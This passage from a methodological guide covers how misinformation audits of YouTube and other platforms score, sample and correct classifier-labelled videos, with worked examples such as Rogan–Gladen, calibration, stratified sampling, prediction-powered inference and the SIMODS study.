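Both scores subtract debunking videos from promoting ones. A list with five of each therefore gets a normalised score of 0, the same as a list of ten cookery videos.

This happens in real audits. Jung, Juneja and Mitra (2024), in *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions*, ran 48 searches about COVID-19 on YouTube for ten days from three cities in the United States and three in South Africa. Of the top ten results, 31.55% supported misinformation and 36.03% opposed it. The normalised score would be −0.04, almost the same as for a page with nothing about COVID-19 on it, although nearly a third of the results were misinformation. (The searches included phrases such as "bill gates vaccine chip", so the share applies to people who search for such things.)

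A score can also get worse without much more misinformation. Tomlein and colleagues found a worse score for vaccine recommendations in 2021 than in 2019. The share of promoting videos had risen by seven percentage points, but the share of debunking videos had fallen by 20, from 29% to 9%, so the loss of debunking videos accounts for nearly three quarters of the apparent deterioration.

Whether that loss is as bad as an equal rise in misinformation is a value judgement. Scoring this way assumes that one debunking video makes up for one promoting video. The assumption has some merit for a search such as "do vaccines cause autism", because the person has asked a question and a good answer near the top may well prevent harm. It makes less sense on a home page. Someone who has never heard of chemtrails is no better off with ten videos debunking them than with ten about football, yet the debunking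 page scores −1 and the football page 0. The assumption also fails if the viewer watches only the promoting video, or if the two videos go to different people.

The simplest solution is to publish the promoting, neutral and debunking shares separately, because readers can calculate the normalised score from the shares but can't recover the shares from the score.

### How much the top of the list should count

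People are more likely to click on the first result than on the tenth, so some weighting by position is reasonable. But the weights in SERP-MS are a convention and are not based on measured clicks. Juneja and colleagues note that click-through rates for YouTube are not available, so they counted differences at every rank equally when they compared participants' search results with unpersonalised ones. They still gave lower-ranked results less weight when they scored misinformation.

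A steeper weighting, in which each video's weight is one divided by its rank, would give the list of ten a score of +0.27 instead of +0.13.

The figure also depends on the length of the list. The first ten results have all the weight in a list of ten but only 36% in a list of 50. Jung and colleagues found more misinformation in South Africa than in the United States in the top ten results, but less in the top 40 and top 50. They cite an estimate that 95% of search traffic goes to the first page of results, which is a good reason to prefer the top ten. An auditor should choose the cut-off before seeing the figures, because afterwards it is easy to pick the one that gives the more striking headline.

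A home page has rows as well as columns, so a single rank doesn't describe an item's position well. *Investigating Misinformation in Online Marketplaces* (2020), an audit of Amazon, uses a variant called FSERP-MS, which weights each item by the position of its row on the page and by its own position within the row. On YouTube, the number of videos in a row depends on the width of the window, so auditors who use such a score need to keep the window the same size.

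### A score that counts the starting video

Juneja and colleagues also applied the rank-weighted score to their five-step trails of up-next recommendations. In a trail, position means the order in which the viewer gets the videos. If only one of the five videos promotes misinformation, the trail scores +0.33 when that video comes first and +0.07 when it comes last. Anyone worried that YouTube gradually leads viewers towards misinformation would want the end of the trail to count at least as much as the beginning.

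There is a bigger problem with these scores. The researchers also published how often one type of video followed another, and from those figures it is possible to work out what YouTube recommended. The ranges cover Democrats, Republicans and independents:

| Starting video | Mean trail score | Recommended videos that support misinformation | Recommended videos that oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports misinformation | +0.28 to +0.33 | 1.8% to 4.2% | 5.5% to 8.5% |
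| Neutral | −0.02 to +0.01 | 3.3% to 5.1% | 3.6% to 5.8% |
| Opposes misinformation | −0.51 to −0.49 | 0.9% to 1.0% | 23% to 26% |

After a supporting video, YouTube recommended more opposing videos than supporting ones, so a score based on the recommendations alone could hardly reach +0.28. The score probably includes the starting video, which the researchers chose themselves. A supporting video followed by four neutral ones would then score +0.33. If the starting video counts as the first of five and each type of recommendation is spread evenly along the trail, the calculated averages match all nine published ones to within 0.02.

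In all three political groups, supporting videos were slightly rarer among the recommendations after a supporting start than after a neutral one. This contradicts Juneja and colleagues' interpretation of the positive scores as a filter bubble in which supporting videos lead to more of the same. Opposing videos did lead to more opposing videos, which made up about a quarter of the recommendations that followed. The researchers also say that YouTube led viewers of supporting videos to only a small number of misinformation videos, which describes their data better than the score does.

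An auditor can avoid this problem by leaving out everything the researchers selected and scoring only what the recommender added.

### Unique videos, appearances and watch time

A share of unique videos shows the range of videos YouTube offered, while a share of appearances also reflects how often it offered each one. The two differ if misinformation videos appear more or less often than others. *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* reports that videos appearing at least ten times made up about 17% of the collection but 26% of the videos promoting misinformation. The share of unique videos therefore probably understates how often the bots came across misinformation.

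However, counting appearances magnifies labelling errors on videos that appear often. One video in that audit appeared 2,695 times, so changing its label alone could move the overall share by 0.7 percentage points.

The number of appearances also depends on how the researchers designed the test. Search results make up half of all appearances in Tomlein's audit because the bots repeated their searches so often. If the bots had searched half as often, search results would have made up a much smaller share, even with no change in YouTube's behaviour. Auditors should therefore report search results, recommendations and home pages separately. If they want one overall figure, they need to decide how much each should count, preferably using data on how people use YouTube.

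Counting appearances also treats a video that someone scrolls past the same as one they watch to the end. Suppose a person watches nine harmless videos for a minute each and one misinformation video for ten minutes. Misinformation makes up 10% of the videos but 53% of the watch time. Watch time is the better measure of how much misinformation the person took in, but it is a poor measure of the recommender alone because it also depends on the viewer's choices.

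Watch time is also of little use as a weight in most sock-puppet audits, because the researchers decide how long the bots watch. Weighting by video length instead can give absurd results. The median video in Tomlein's audit lasted about 15 minutes and the longest 24 hours, so the longest would count as much as 98 median videos. Videos could also be weighted by views, and PPC Land's *TikTok leads platforms in misinformation exposure new EU study reveals* describes the SIMODS results as exposure-weighted, but platform-wide views don't show what a particular account received.

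### All videos or only those on the topic

The choice of denominator can matter more than the choice of formula. These are shares of unique videos in Juneja's election audit:

| Denominator | All data | Search results |
|---|---|---|
| All videos | 431 of 46,998 (0.9%) | 103 of 4,901 (2.1%) |
| Videos about the election | 431 of 3,957 (10.9%) | 103 of 1,940 (5.3%) |

The share of videos that supported misinformation was more than twice as high in the search results as in the data as a whole. Among election videos alone, the share was half as high in the search results. The figures differ because the software had searched for election videos, so the search results included many more of them.

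The share of all videos that are misinformation is the right figure for estimating how much misinformation a user encounters. The share of election videos that are misinformation is better for judging how YouTube handles the subject when it comes up, but an auditor who uses only this figure could criticise YouTube for an improvement. Suppose a feed of 1,000 videos has 100 about the election, ten of them misinformation, and YouTube then cuts the election videos to 20, four of them misinformation. The share of election videos that are misinformation doubles from 10% to 20%, even though the user sees four misinformation videos instead of ten.

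The narrower denominator also depends on a second label, which records whether each video is about the election. If a classifier misses neutral election news, those videos drop out of the denominator and the share of misinformation goes up, even if every misinformation label is correct.

### Averages that hide the worst feeds

Suppose each of the 100 accounts in an audit receives 100 videos. Five accounts get 40 misinformation videos each and the other 95 get none. The average share is 2%, but no account has a share close to the average. The median is 0%, which is even less informative about the five. This pattern is plausible, since Chen and colleagues found that exposure to extremist channels was concentrated among resentful users who sought out those channels.

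The auditor also has to decide whether to average the accounts' shares or pool all their videos. Imagine nine people who each receive 100 videos, none of them misinformation, and a tenth who receives 1,100, half of them misinformation. Averaging the ten shares gives each person equal weight and yields 5%, while pooling gives each video equal weight and yields 27.5%. Neither figure shows that nine people received no misinformation, so it is worth publishing the distribution, or at least the percentage of accounts whose share of misinformation exceeds a stated level.

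Averaging over topics causes the same problem. In Tomlein's audit, the average score for the top ten recommendations rose only from −0.07 to 0.01 after the bots watched 40 conspiracy videos. For 9/11, however, the share of promoting videos rose from 14% to 43%. The overall change was small partly because the score for the moon landing fell from −0.20 to −0.40.

An average over searches also gives every phrase equal weight, whether millions of people type it or hardly anyone does. In Juneja's audit, 84 of the 88 searches had negative scores, and the four with positive scores included "ballots in garbage" and "voting machine fraud". How much those four matter depends on how many people use them.

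### Videos with no label

Some videos never get a label, often because they disappear before anyone can watch them. Missing transcripts can also leave videos unlabelled, as in an audit of TikTok during the 2024 US election. Auditors usually either leave such videos out, which is accurate only if they resemble the labelled ones, or count them as neutral, which is accurate only if none of them promotes misinformation.

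Juneja and colleagues gave a value of 0 to videos removed after data collection. They say these were under 1% of the total and that the resulting estimate is conservative. But removed videos are unlikely to be typical, since more than half of the supporting videos in their training set had also disappeared.

It is possible to see how much the missing labels could matter without guessing what the videos contained. If h of n videos are known to be harmful and u have no label, the auditor first counts the unlabelled videos as all harmless and then as all harmful:

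lowest possible share = h / n

highest possible share = (h + u) / n

In the election data, 431 of 46,998 videos supported misinformation, and about 470 (1% of the total) had disappeared. The share supporting misinformation is therefore between 0.9%, if none of the missing videos did, and 1.9%, if all of them did. The upper bound is twice the lower one, though the same gap of one percentage point would hardly matter if the known share were 20%. The true figure is probably nearer the lower bound, because ordinary videos disappear as well.

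Tomlein's audit has a similar gap. The annotators and the classifier together labelled 722 of the 17,405 videos as promoting misinformation. About 720 had no usable label, some probably because they appeared only below the tenth recommendation, where the team did not use the classifier. If the existing labels are correct, the share of promoting videos is therefore between 4.1% and 8.3%.

An unlabelled video could be a debunking video, so counting it as neutral doesn't give the lowest possible normalised score or SERP-MS. To find the range, the auditor has to score it as −1 and then as +1. If the neutral video at rank 2 in the list of ten had disappeared, SERP-MS could be anywhere from −0.04 to +0.29, so one missing video would leave its sign unknown. At rank 10, a missing video can move the score by no more than 0.02 in either direction.

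Auditors should also check that they have treated missing videos the way they say they have. *Towards Understanding and Defending Against Algorithmically Curated Misinformation* (Juneja, 2023) reproduces the audit by Hussein's team and reports that the audit discarded nine videos with an unclear stance and 35 that YouTube had removed. But the published totals of 501 debunking, 1,980 neutral and 462 promoting videos add up to 2,943, which is the number of videos before those 44 were removed. The 44 were probably counted as neutral. Including them lowers the promoting share only slightly, from 15.9% to 15.7%, but the effect would be larger in an audit with more missing videos.

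The best way to narrow the bounds is to save what the annotators need on the day the software records the video. Tomlein's team requested titles, lengths and other details later and could not get them for 1,568 videos, or 9% of the collection. Saving more material raises an ethical question, because an uploader who deletes a video may not want researchers to keep a copy. Juneja chose not to collect or annotate videos that YouTube had taken down. One compromise is to save only the transcript and a few frames, and delete them once the video has a label.

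## Correcting a measured share for classifier errors

When a classifier labels the videos, its mistakes affect the share it flags. Researchers who know how often it makes each kind of mistake can estimate the true share from the flagged share. The calculation is short, but the result can be badly wrong if the error rates come from a different set of videos.

### From the flagged share to the true share

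Call the true share of misinformation in a feed p and the share the classifier flags q. The classifier flags misinformation videos at a rate equal to its recall, and all other videos at its false-positive rate (FPR), so

q = p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR

Solving for p gives

p = (q − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula, now called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, in 1978. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), researchers have recently used such corrections mostly in medicine, for example to estimate how common COVID-19 was from imperfect tests.

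The classifier that Tomlein's team trained for *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* makes a good example, because the team published its confusion matrix:

| Reference label | Predicted promoting | Predicted neutral | Predicted debunking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting | 262 | 75 | 68 | 405 |
| Neutral | 55 | 1,324 | 80 | 1,459 |
| Debunking | 66 | 132 | 560 | 758 |

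The classifier correctly flagged 262 of the 405 videos that promote misinformation, a recall of 64.7%. It also wrongly flagged 121 of the 2,217 neutral and debunking videos, a false-positive rate of 5.5%. Of the 383 videos it flagged in total, 68% were flagged correctly.

Now suppose the classifier labels a feed of 10,000 videos, of which 200 (2%) promote misinformation. It flags 129 of the 200 and 535 of the other 9,800. The flagged share is therefore 6.6%, more than three times the true share, and only 19% of the flags are right. The formula recovers the truth:

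p = (0.0664 − 0.0546) / (0.6469 − 0.0546) = 0.02

Precision fell from 68% to 19% because promoting videos made up 15% of the test set but only 2% of the feed. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect. The same two error rates give very different results at different true shares:

| True share | Flagged share | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| 2% | 6.6% | 19% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 57% |
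| 30% | 23.2% | 84% |

Misses and false positives cancel out when the true share is about 13%. An auditor who counts flags overstates the share when it is lower than that and understates it when it is higher.

For rare categories, the false-positive rate matters much more than recall. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing service Pinterest measures rule-breaking content. If 0.1% of views go to such content, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that about half of the flagged views are mistakes, whereas missing a tenth of the true cases lowers the measured share by no more than a tenth. As a rule of thumb, Pinterest applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share. In the 2% feed above, the false-positive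 rate is more than eight tenths of the measured share.

The corrected share is sensitive to the false-positive rate. An unfinished draft of *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* reports an earlier test of the same design on fewer videos. In that test, the classifier correctly flagged 167 of 241 promoting videos and wrongly flagged 46 of 1,093 neutral and 21 of 637 debunking ones, which gives a recall of 69.3% and a false-positive rate of 3.9%. At those rates, a feed with 2% misinformation would have 5.2% of its videos flagged, and 27% of the flags would be right, compared with 71% in the test set. An auditor who corrected the 6.6% from the example above with the draft's error rates would report 4.2% instead of 2%, even though the two false-positive rates differ by only 1.6 percentage points.

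### Differences between two feeds

Classifier errors also shrink differences. Suppose misinformation makes up 20% of one group's feeds and 10% of another's. With the published error rates, the classifier flags 17.3% and 11.4%, so a real gap of 10 points looks like one of 5.9. With the draft's rates it would be about 6.5. In general,

measured gap = true gap × (recall − FPR)

and dividing the measured gap by recall minus FPR restores the true one. An auditor who finds only a small difference between two groups may therefore be looking at a larger one. This works only if the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both groups, which is doubtful when the groups watch videos from different political parties.

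The error rates can differ between feeds even when the classifier treats every kind of video consistently. The 5.5% false-positive rate is an average of two quite different figures, because the classifier flagged 3.8% of neutral videos and 8.7% of debunking ones. Imagine that YouTube replaces some of the neutral videos in a feed with debunking ones and leaves the misinformation as it was:

| | Before | After |
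|---|---|---|
| Truly promoting | 2% | 2% |
| Truly neutral | 88% | 58% |
| Truly debunking | 10% | 40% |
| Flagged as promoting | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| Corrected with two categories | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Corrected with three categories | 2.0% | 2.0% |

An auditor who counted flagged videos would wrongly conclude that YouTube was recommending more misinformation, when it had only added rebuttals to its recommendations. The two-category correction makes this error worse because it gives a rise from zero to 2.5%.

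The three-category correction avoids the problem by using the whole confusion matrix. Dividing each row by its total gives the rate at which each kind of video receives each label. If P, N and D are the true shares of promoting, neutral and debunking videos, the shares the classifier reports are

- promoting: q₁ = 0.647P + 0.038N + 0.087D
- neutral: q₂ = 0.185P + 0.907N + 0.174D
- debunking: q₃ = 0.168P + 0.055N + 0.739D

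These are three equations with three unknowns. In matrix form, q = Mp, and inverting the matrix gives p = M⁻¹q. For the promoting share, the solution is

P = 1.608q₁ − 0.056q₂ − 0.176q₃

In the "after" feed, the classifier labels 6.96% of videos as promoting, 59.97% as neutral and 33.07% as debunking, and the formula converts these figures back to 2.0%. The subtraction for q₃ is larger because the classifier so often labels debunking videos as promoting.

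### When the correction fails

Tomlein's team ran the classifier on 13,801 videos that nobody had labelled by hand, and it flagged 478, or 3.5%. At a false-positive rate of 5.5%, it would have been expected to flag about 750 even if the feed had contained no misinformation. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimated true share of −3.4%.

Using three categories doesn't help, because even a feed of only neutral videos should have had 3.8% of its videos flagged. Chance variation in the test could explain a difference this small only if nearly everything in the feed was neutral, but the classifier labelled much of it as debunking. More likely, the error rates were lower in the feed than in the test, as with GPT-4.1 in Pecher's audit, which also flagged far fewer vaccine videos than its test errors implied. Many of the unlabelled videos came from the home page and were probably easier to classify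 correctly.

These corrections often have a common weakness, which is that they use error rates measured on another set of videos. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. It applies error rates from one kind of pair to another and calls this "a plausible but untested assumption". Pinterest avoids the assumption by drawing its test items from the stream it wants to measure, with the same sampling method.

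A negative estimate can also arise by chance alone, especially in short lists. With the published error rates and a list of 20 recommendations, the corrected share is −9.2% if the classifier flags none of them, −0.8% if it flags one and 7.7% if it flags two. An auditor who replaces negative values with zero in every list and then averages the results will overstate the share, because this removes only the errors on the low side. It is better to pool the lists first and correct the total once.

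A limited test set makes the corrected share uncertain, however large the feed is. Suppose the classifier flags exactly 6.6% of a very large feed. With the 2,622 test videos in the published matrix, the corrected share is 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 3.6%. With only 300 harmless videos in the test set, the margin would be more than four points either way, too wide to be useful for a share of 2%. Having few misinformation videos in the test set makes recall uncertain too. If the classifier caught 13 out of 20, its recall could be anywhere from 43% to 82%, and that alone would make the corrected share range from 3.2% down to 1.5%.

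Many audits publish a margin of error for the flagged share that leaves out the uncertainty in the classifier's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* includes both sources of uncertainty by simulation. Each of 10,000 runs resamples the papers, draws new values for the classifier's two error rates from the range the test allows, and applies the correction formula. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. An auditor of YouTube could do the same by resampling accounts rather than videos, since videos shown to the same account are related. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to language models and suggests choosing the human-labelled test cases adaptively to narrow the interval.

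The formula becomes unstable when the classifier is poor. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the interval can widen sharply when recall minus FPR is small, because every error in q is divided by that difference. At a recall of 20% and an FPR of 10%, a one-point error in the flagged share becomes a ten-point error in the corrected one. The formula also can't recover the true share if the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked AI agents for defects, found about a fifth of the known kinds, and in one case flagged none. A rate near zero from such a checker gives almost no information about the true rate.

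### Adding up calibrated probabilities

Turning a classifier's score into a yes or no discards information, because a video that scores 0.51 counts the same as one that scores 0.99. The alternative is to find out what each score means and add up the probabilities:

p = (1/N) × Σ c(sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the score of video i, N is the number of videos, and c is the calibration curve, which gives the share of videos with a certain score that people label as misinformation. The simplest way to estimate the curve is to divide the scores into bands and label a sample from each. An invented feed might look like this:

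| Score | Videos | Share that is misinformation | Estimated misinformation videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 9,000 | 0.5% | 45 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 600 | 5% | 30 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 250 | 30% | 75 |
| Above 0.8 | 150 | 80% | 120 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 270 |

The estimate is 2.7%. An auditor who counted every video scoring above 0.5 would report 4%. Faddoul and colleagues weighted only the flagged videos. Their method would give 195 videos here, or just under 2%, because it leaves out the 75 misinformation videos that scored below 0.5.

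Adding up the raw scores instead can overstate the share. If the average scores in the four bands were 0.05, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.9, the sum would be 9.6% of the feed, mostly because thousands of harmless videos each contribute a little. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, found a similar overestimate in a simulation where the true share was 20%. A good classifier's raw scores gave almost 40%, while the calibrated scores gave 20.4%.

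It is harder to reuse a calibration curve on a new feed without labelling more videos. Wu and Resnick explain that this always requires something to stay the same between feeds. One possibility is that videos with a given score are still equally likely to be misinformation. For example, if 30% of videos scoring between 0.5 and 0.8 were misinformation in the old feed, 30% are in the new one. The other is that misinformation videos keep the same distribution of scores, and so do harmless ones. Recall and the false-positive rate then stay the same too, as Rogan–Gladen requires. These two assumptions can't both hold if the true share of misinformation changes. If YouTube removes half the flat-earth videos from a feed and nothing else, the classifier still catches the same fraction of those that remain, but a video with a high score is now less likely to be misinformation.

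Wu and Resnick simulated both situations with a strong and a weak classifier, and in each case estimated the new share under both assumptions:

| What really stayed the same | Classifier | True share | Estimate assuming stable error rates | Estimate assuming stable calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Strong | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| Error rates | Weak | 60% | 61% | 24% |
| Calibration | Strong | 60% | 63% | 58% |
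| Calibration | Weak | 33% | 98% | 33% |

The wrong assumption shifts the corrected share by a few percentage points when the classifier is strong, but can change it from a third of videos to nearly all of them when the classifier is weak. Improving a classifier is therefore worthwhile even if the auditor plans to correct its output.

They then estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic during 2022, using Perspective, the Google service that also rated comments for Faddoul's classifier. To calibrate it, crowd workers had labelled more than 1,100 comments from each platform. On average, the estimates were 12.9% for YouTube, 9.4% for Twitter and 7.8% for Reddit. The calibration curves differed between platforms, and a comment with a score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on Twitter or Reddit. The choice of assumption affected the estimates far more than sampling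 error did. Towards the end of the year, the estimate for Twitter was lower than Reddit's under one assumption and higher under the other.

In May 2022, Perspective began giving many of the same comments much lower scores. The raw estimates dropped at once, although commenters had presumably not suddenly become more polite. Wu and Resnick recalibrated the new version on their old labelled comments, and the estimates that assumed stable calibration then hardly changed, which they treat as evidence for that assumption in their data. They also suggest running two unrelated classifiers and preferring the assumption under which both give similar estimates. Neither assumption is safe for video audits when the topics change, and labelling a few hundred new videos would settle the matter more reliably than argument.

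### Checking the flags and sampling the rest

In the invented feed, reviewing every flagged video, as Papadamou's team did, means watching 400 videos and confirming 195, or 1.95% of the feed. Dividing by recall would account for the 75 missed videos:

p = confirmed videos / (N × recall)

With a recall of 195 out of 270, or 72%, this gives the correct share of 2.7%. But to learn the recall for this feed, the auditor has to label some of the videos that the classifier did not flag.

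Stratified sampling does both jobs at once. The auditor divides the feed into score bands, labels a random sample from each, and gives each band its proper weight:

p = Σ (Nₕ/N) × (misinformation found in band h / videos labelled in band h)

Nₕ is the number of videos in the band. Another way to write the same estimate is to count each misinformation video as 1/π videos, where π was its chance of selection:

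p = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if people label video i as misinformation and 0 if they don't, and the sum covers only the labelled videos. If an auditor labels one in ten videos from a band, each misinformation video found there counts as ten. These inverse-probability weights correct for the auditor's choice to oversample suspicious videos.

A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people make the final decision about every video in the sample. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends the method to platforms for this reason.

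The auditor can minimise the margin of error for a fixed number of labels by using Neyman allocation. This gives each band labels in proportion to Nₕ × √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), where Nₕ is the band's size and pₕ is its share of misinformation. Larger bands and bands with a share closer to 50% therefore get more labels. In the invented feed, 1,000 labels allocated this way give a margin of about ±0.6 percentage points, compared with ±1.0 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need almost 3,000 labels to reach ±0.6.

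If the auditor wants the share of appearances instead of unique videos, popular videos should have a higher chance of selection. Pinterest makes the chance roughly proportional to a post's views multiplied by its risk score, and adds a small constant to the score so that every post can be picked. The estimate becomes

p = Σ (Cᵢyᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ/πᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the number of views, or of appearances in an audit. Dobi and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the risk score when choosing posts. A harmful post with a low score then has a tiny chance of selection, and if it does get picked, its huge weight can dominate the day's estimate.

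### Combining human labels with the classifier's output

The methods so far use the classifier to choose which videos people label. An auditor can also use its output for the unlabelled videos in the estimate itself. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the share the classifier flags and subtract its average error on a random sample that people have labelled:

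p = (1/N) × Σ ŷᵢ − (1/n) × Σ (ŷⱼ − yⱼ)

The first sum is over the N unlabelled videos and the second is over the n videos that people labelled. ŷ is the classifier's label and y is the human label. Suppose the classifier flags 4.0% of 10,000 unlabelled videos. People label another 1,000 videos from the same feed and find that 30 promote misinformation. The classifier flags 46 of these 1,000 videos, including 22 of the 30. Its average error on the labelled videos is 4.6% − 3.0% = 1.6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 4.0% − 1.6% = 2.4%.

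This calculation works for any pattern of classifier errors and doesn't require separate estimates of recall and the false-positive rate. It does require that the labelled videos are a random sample of the feed and that the classifier was not trained on them.

A later version, called PPI++, controls how much influence the classifier has:

p = ȳ + λ × (flagged share of the unlabelled videos − flagged share of the sample)

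ȳ is the share that people found in the sample. At λ = 0 the auditor ignores the classifier, and at λ = 1 the formula is the same as the original one. The best value is

λ = [N/(N + n)] × cov(y, ŷ) / var(ŷ)

which is high when the classifier's labels closely follow the human ones. In the example it is 0.43. These are the results of four methods on the same invented data, with approximate 95% margins:

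| Method | Estimate | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.2% | ±1.6 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 2.4% | ±1.2 |
| Human labels only | 3.0% | ±1.1 |
| PPI++ | 2.7% | ±0.9 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen when both use the same random sample of human labels. In this example, Rogan–Gladen and the original prediction-powered method are both less precise than using the human labels alone, because the classifier makes 32 mistakes in a sample with only 30 misinformation videos. Rogan–Gladen is therefore mainly useful when the human labels come from an existing test set and nobody can label the feed itself, but the error rates it uses are also least trustworthy in that situation.

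Design-based supervised learning combines this idea with unequal sampling. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, give every video a corrected value:

ỹᵢ = gᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ) × (yᵢ − gᵢ)

gᵢ is the predicted probability that video i is misinformation, Rᵢ is 1 if people labelled the video and 0 if they didn't, and πᵢ is its chance of selection. The average of all the corrected values is the estimate. Take a video with a prediction of 0.1 and a 5% chance of selection. If nobody labels it, its value is 0.1. If people label it as misinformation, its value is 0.1 + 0.9/0.05, or 18.1. Neither number makes sense for a single video, but over many draws they average 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 18.1 = 1, which is the correct value for a misinformation video. To keep the predictions honest, the researchers split the videos into groups and predict each group with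 a model fitted on labels from the others.

Tests of design-based supervised learning covered 17 sets of labelled text, including one of 500 items about misinformation. The language model Flan-UL2 labelled 78% of these items correctly. Using its labels uncorrected gave an average error of nine percentage points, and the 95% interval contained the true share less than 1% of the time. With 100 human labels, design-based supervised learning had almost no bias, and its interval contained the true share 96% of the time. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 human labels alone, an improvement equivalent to adding about 35 human labels. On a set about toxicity, where the model was right only 57% of the time, the typical error fell only from 5.0 to 4.9 points.

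Researchers can also use the corrected values in a regression to compare groups of videos or accounts. The method requires that the whole feed is available before labelling starts and that every video has a known, nonzero chance of selection, which auditors can usually ensure. It corrects the classifier only towards the human labels, so any mistakes the annotators share remain in the result.

### How to spend 1,000 human labels

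Suppose an auditor has collected the feed of 10,000 unique videos from the calibration example and can pay for 1,000 labels. If the category were common, say between a fifth and four fifths of the feed, the sensible choice would be to label a random 1,000 and ignore the classifier, as Wu and Resnick advise. The margin would be about three points at most. For a rare category, this procedure gets more out of the money:

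1. **Decide what to count.** Choose between unique videos and appearances, and treat search results, recommendations and home pages separately if each needs its own figure. Each separate figure needs its own share of the labels.
2. **Score every video.** Use one fixed version of the classifier, and keep the scores.
3. **Set aside 100 labels for second opinions.** A second annotator labels 100 of the sampled videos independently, so that readers can see how far people agree. That leaves 900 videos to sample.
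4. **Run a pilot.** Label 50 random videos from each of the four score bands. The pilot will often find no misinformation in the lowest band. The auditor should then assume a share of about 0.5% to 1% there, because assuming zero would give the largest band no further labels.
5. **Allocate the other 700 labels.** Use Neyman allocation, counting the pilot labels towards each band's total. Choose the videos at random within each band and record their chance of selection.
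6. **Label without showing the score.** Annotators who know that the classifier flagged a video may look harder for something wrong with it.
7. **Weight the results.** Multiply the share found in each band by the number of videos in the band, and add up the four results.

The outcome might look like this:

| Score | Videos in the feed | Pilot labels | Further labels | Misinformation found | Estimate for the band |
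|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 9,000 | 50 | 558 | 3 of 608 | 44 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 600 | 50 | 75 | 6 of 125 | 29 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 250 | 50 | 60 | 33 of 110 | 75 |
| Above 0.8 | 150 | 50 | 7 | 46 of 57 | 121 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 700 | 88 of 900 | 269 |

The estimate is 2.7%, with an approximate 95% interval of 2.1% to 3.3%. Without the weights, the auditor would have reported 88 out of 900, or 9.8%. A random sample of 900 would have contained about 24 misinformation videos, too few to study their types.

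Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the three videos in the lowest band, each of which represents about 15 videos. With so few cases, the true number in that band could be anywhere from 9 to 129, and 129 would raise the total to 3.5%. The upper limit of the standard interval is therefore a little too low. If the budget grew, most of the extra labels should go to this band.

The auditor can publish the flagged share of 4% next to the corrected share, along with the scores, the human labels and each video's chance of selection, so that others can repeat the calculation. In a second audit a year later, the auditor can first check the old calibration with 200 new labels spread over the four bands. If the share of misinformation in any band has clearly changed, the old calibration no longer applies and the new feed needs its own full sample.

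## Estimating misinformation across whole platforms, with its uncertainty

An auditor who has saved a feed can draw a random sample from it, but researchers who want to know how much misinformation people see across all of TikTok or YouTube can't sample this way, because only the companies have a record of every view. The researchers have to build a substitute for that record, and how they build it can affect the result more than the annotators' work does.

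SIMODS, a project led by the non-profit Science Feedback, is a good case because the team has described its method in detail and measured twice. It covers Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. It samples widely viewed posts on chosen topics, not posts from a recommendation feed. Views count equally whether they come from the For You page, a search, a subscription or a friend's link. A result of 25% for TikTok therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the posts in a user's feed are misinformation.

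### How SIMODS chooses its posts

The team followed the same basic steps in both waves, the first from 17 March to 13 April 2025 and the second in October 2025:

1. Fact-checkers chose about 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half are neutral, such as "Zelensky" or "migrants". The other half are either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam".
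2. The team searched for these keywords and collected the posts it found. LinkedIn supplied a random sample of its posts instead. The result was 2.6 million posts in the first wave and 3.3 million in the second.
3. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed irrelevant posts, such as celebrity gossip, from a random part of this collection. For TikTok and YouTube, it worked from transcripts.
4. Software drew 500 posts per platform and country, with each post's chance of selection in proportion to its views.
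5. One fact-checker labelled every post, and a second independently labelled a random fifth.

The fourth step is to draw posts in proportion to their views, so that the sample can be used to estimate misinformation's share of views. If one misinformation video has a million views and 100 harmless videos have 10,000 views each, misinformation makes up about 1% of the videos but half of the views. Each draw then has a 50% chance of picking the misinformation video.

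This method is exact only if the software can draw the same post more than once. If it drew 50 different videos from these 101, the popular one would make up 2% of the sample instead of 50%. The problem is greatest in a small collection. In the spring, the team had only 15,270 TikTok videos, or fewer than 4,000 per language, from which to draw 500. If it allowed no repeats, the most-viewed videos had less weight than their share of views.

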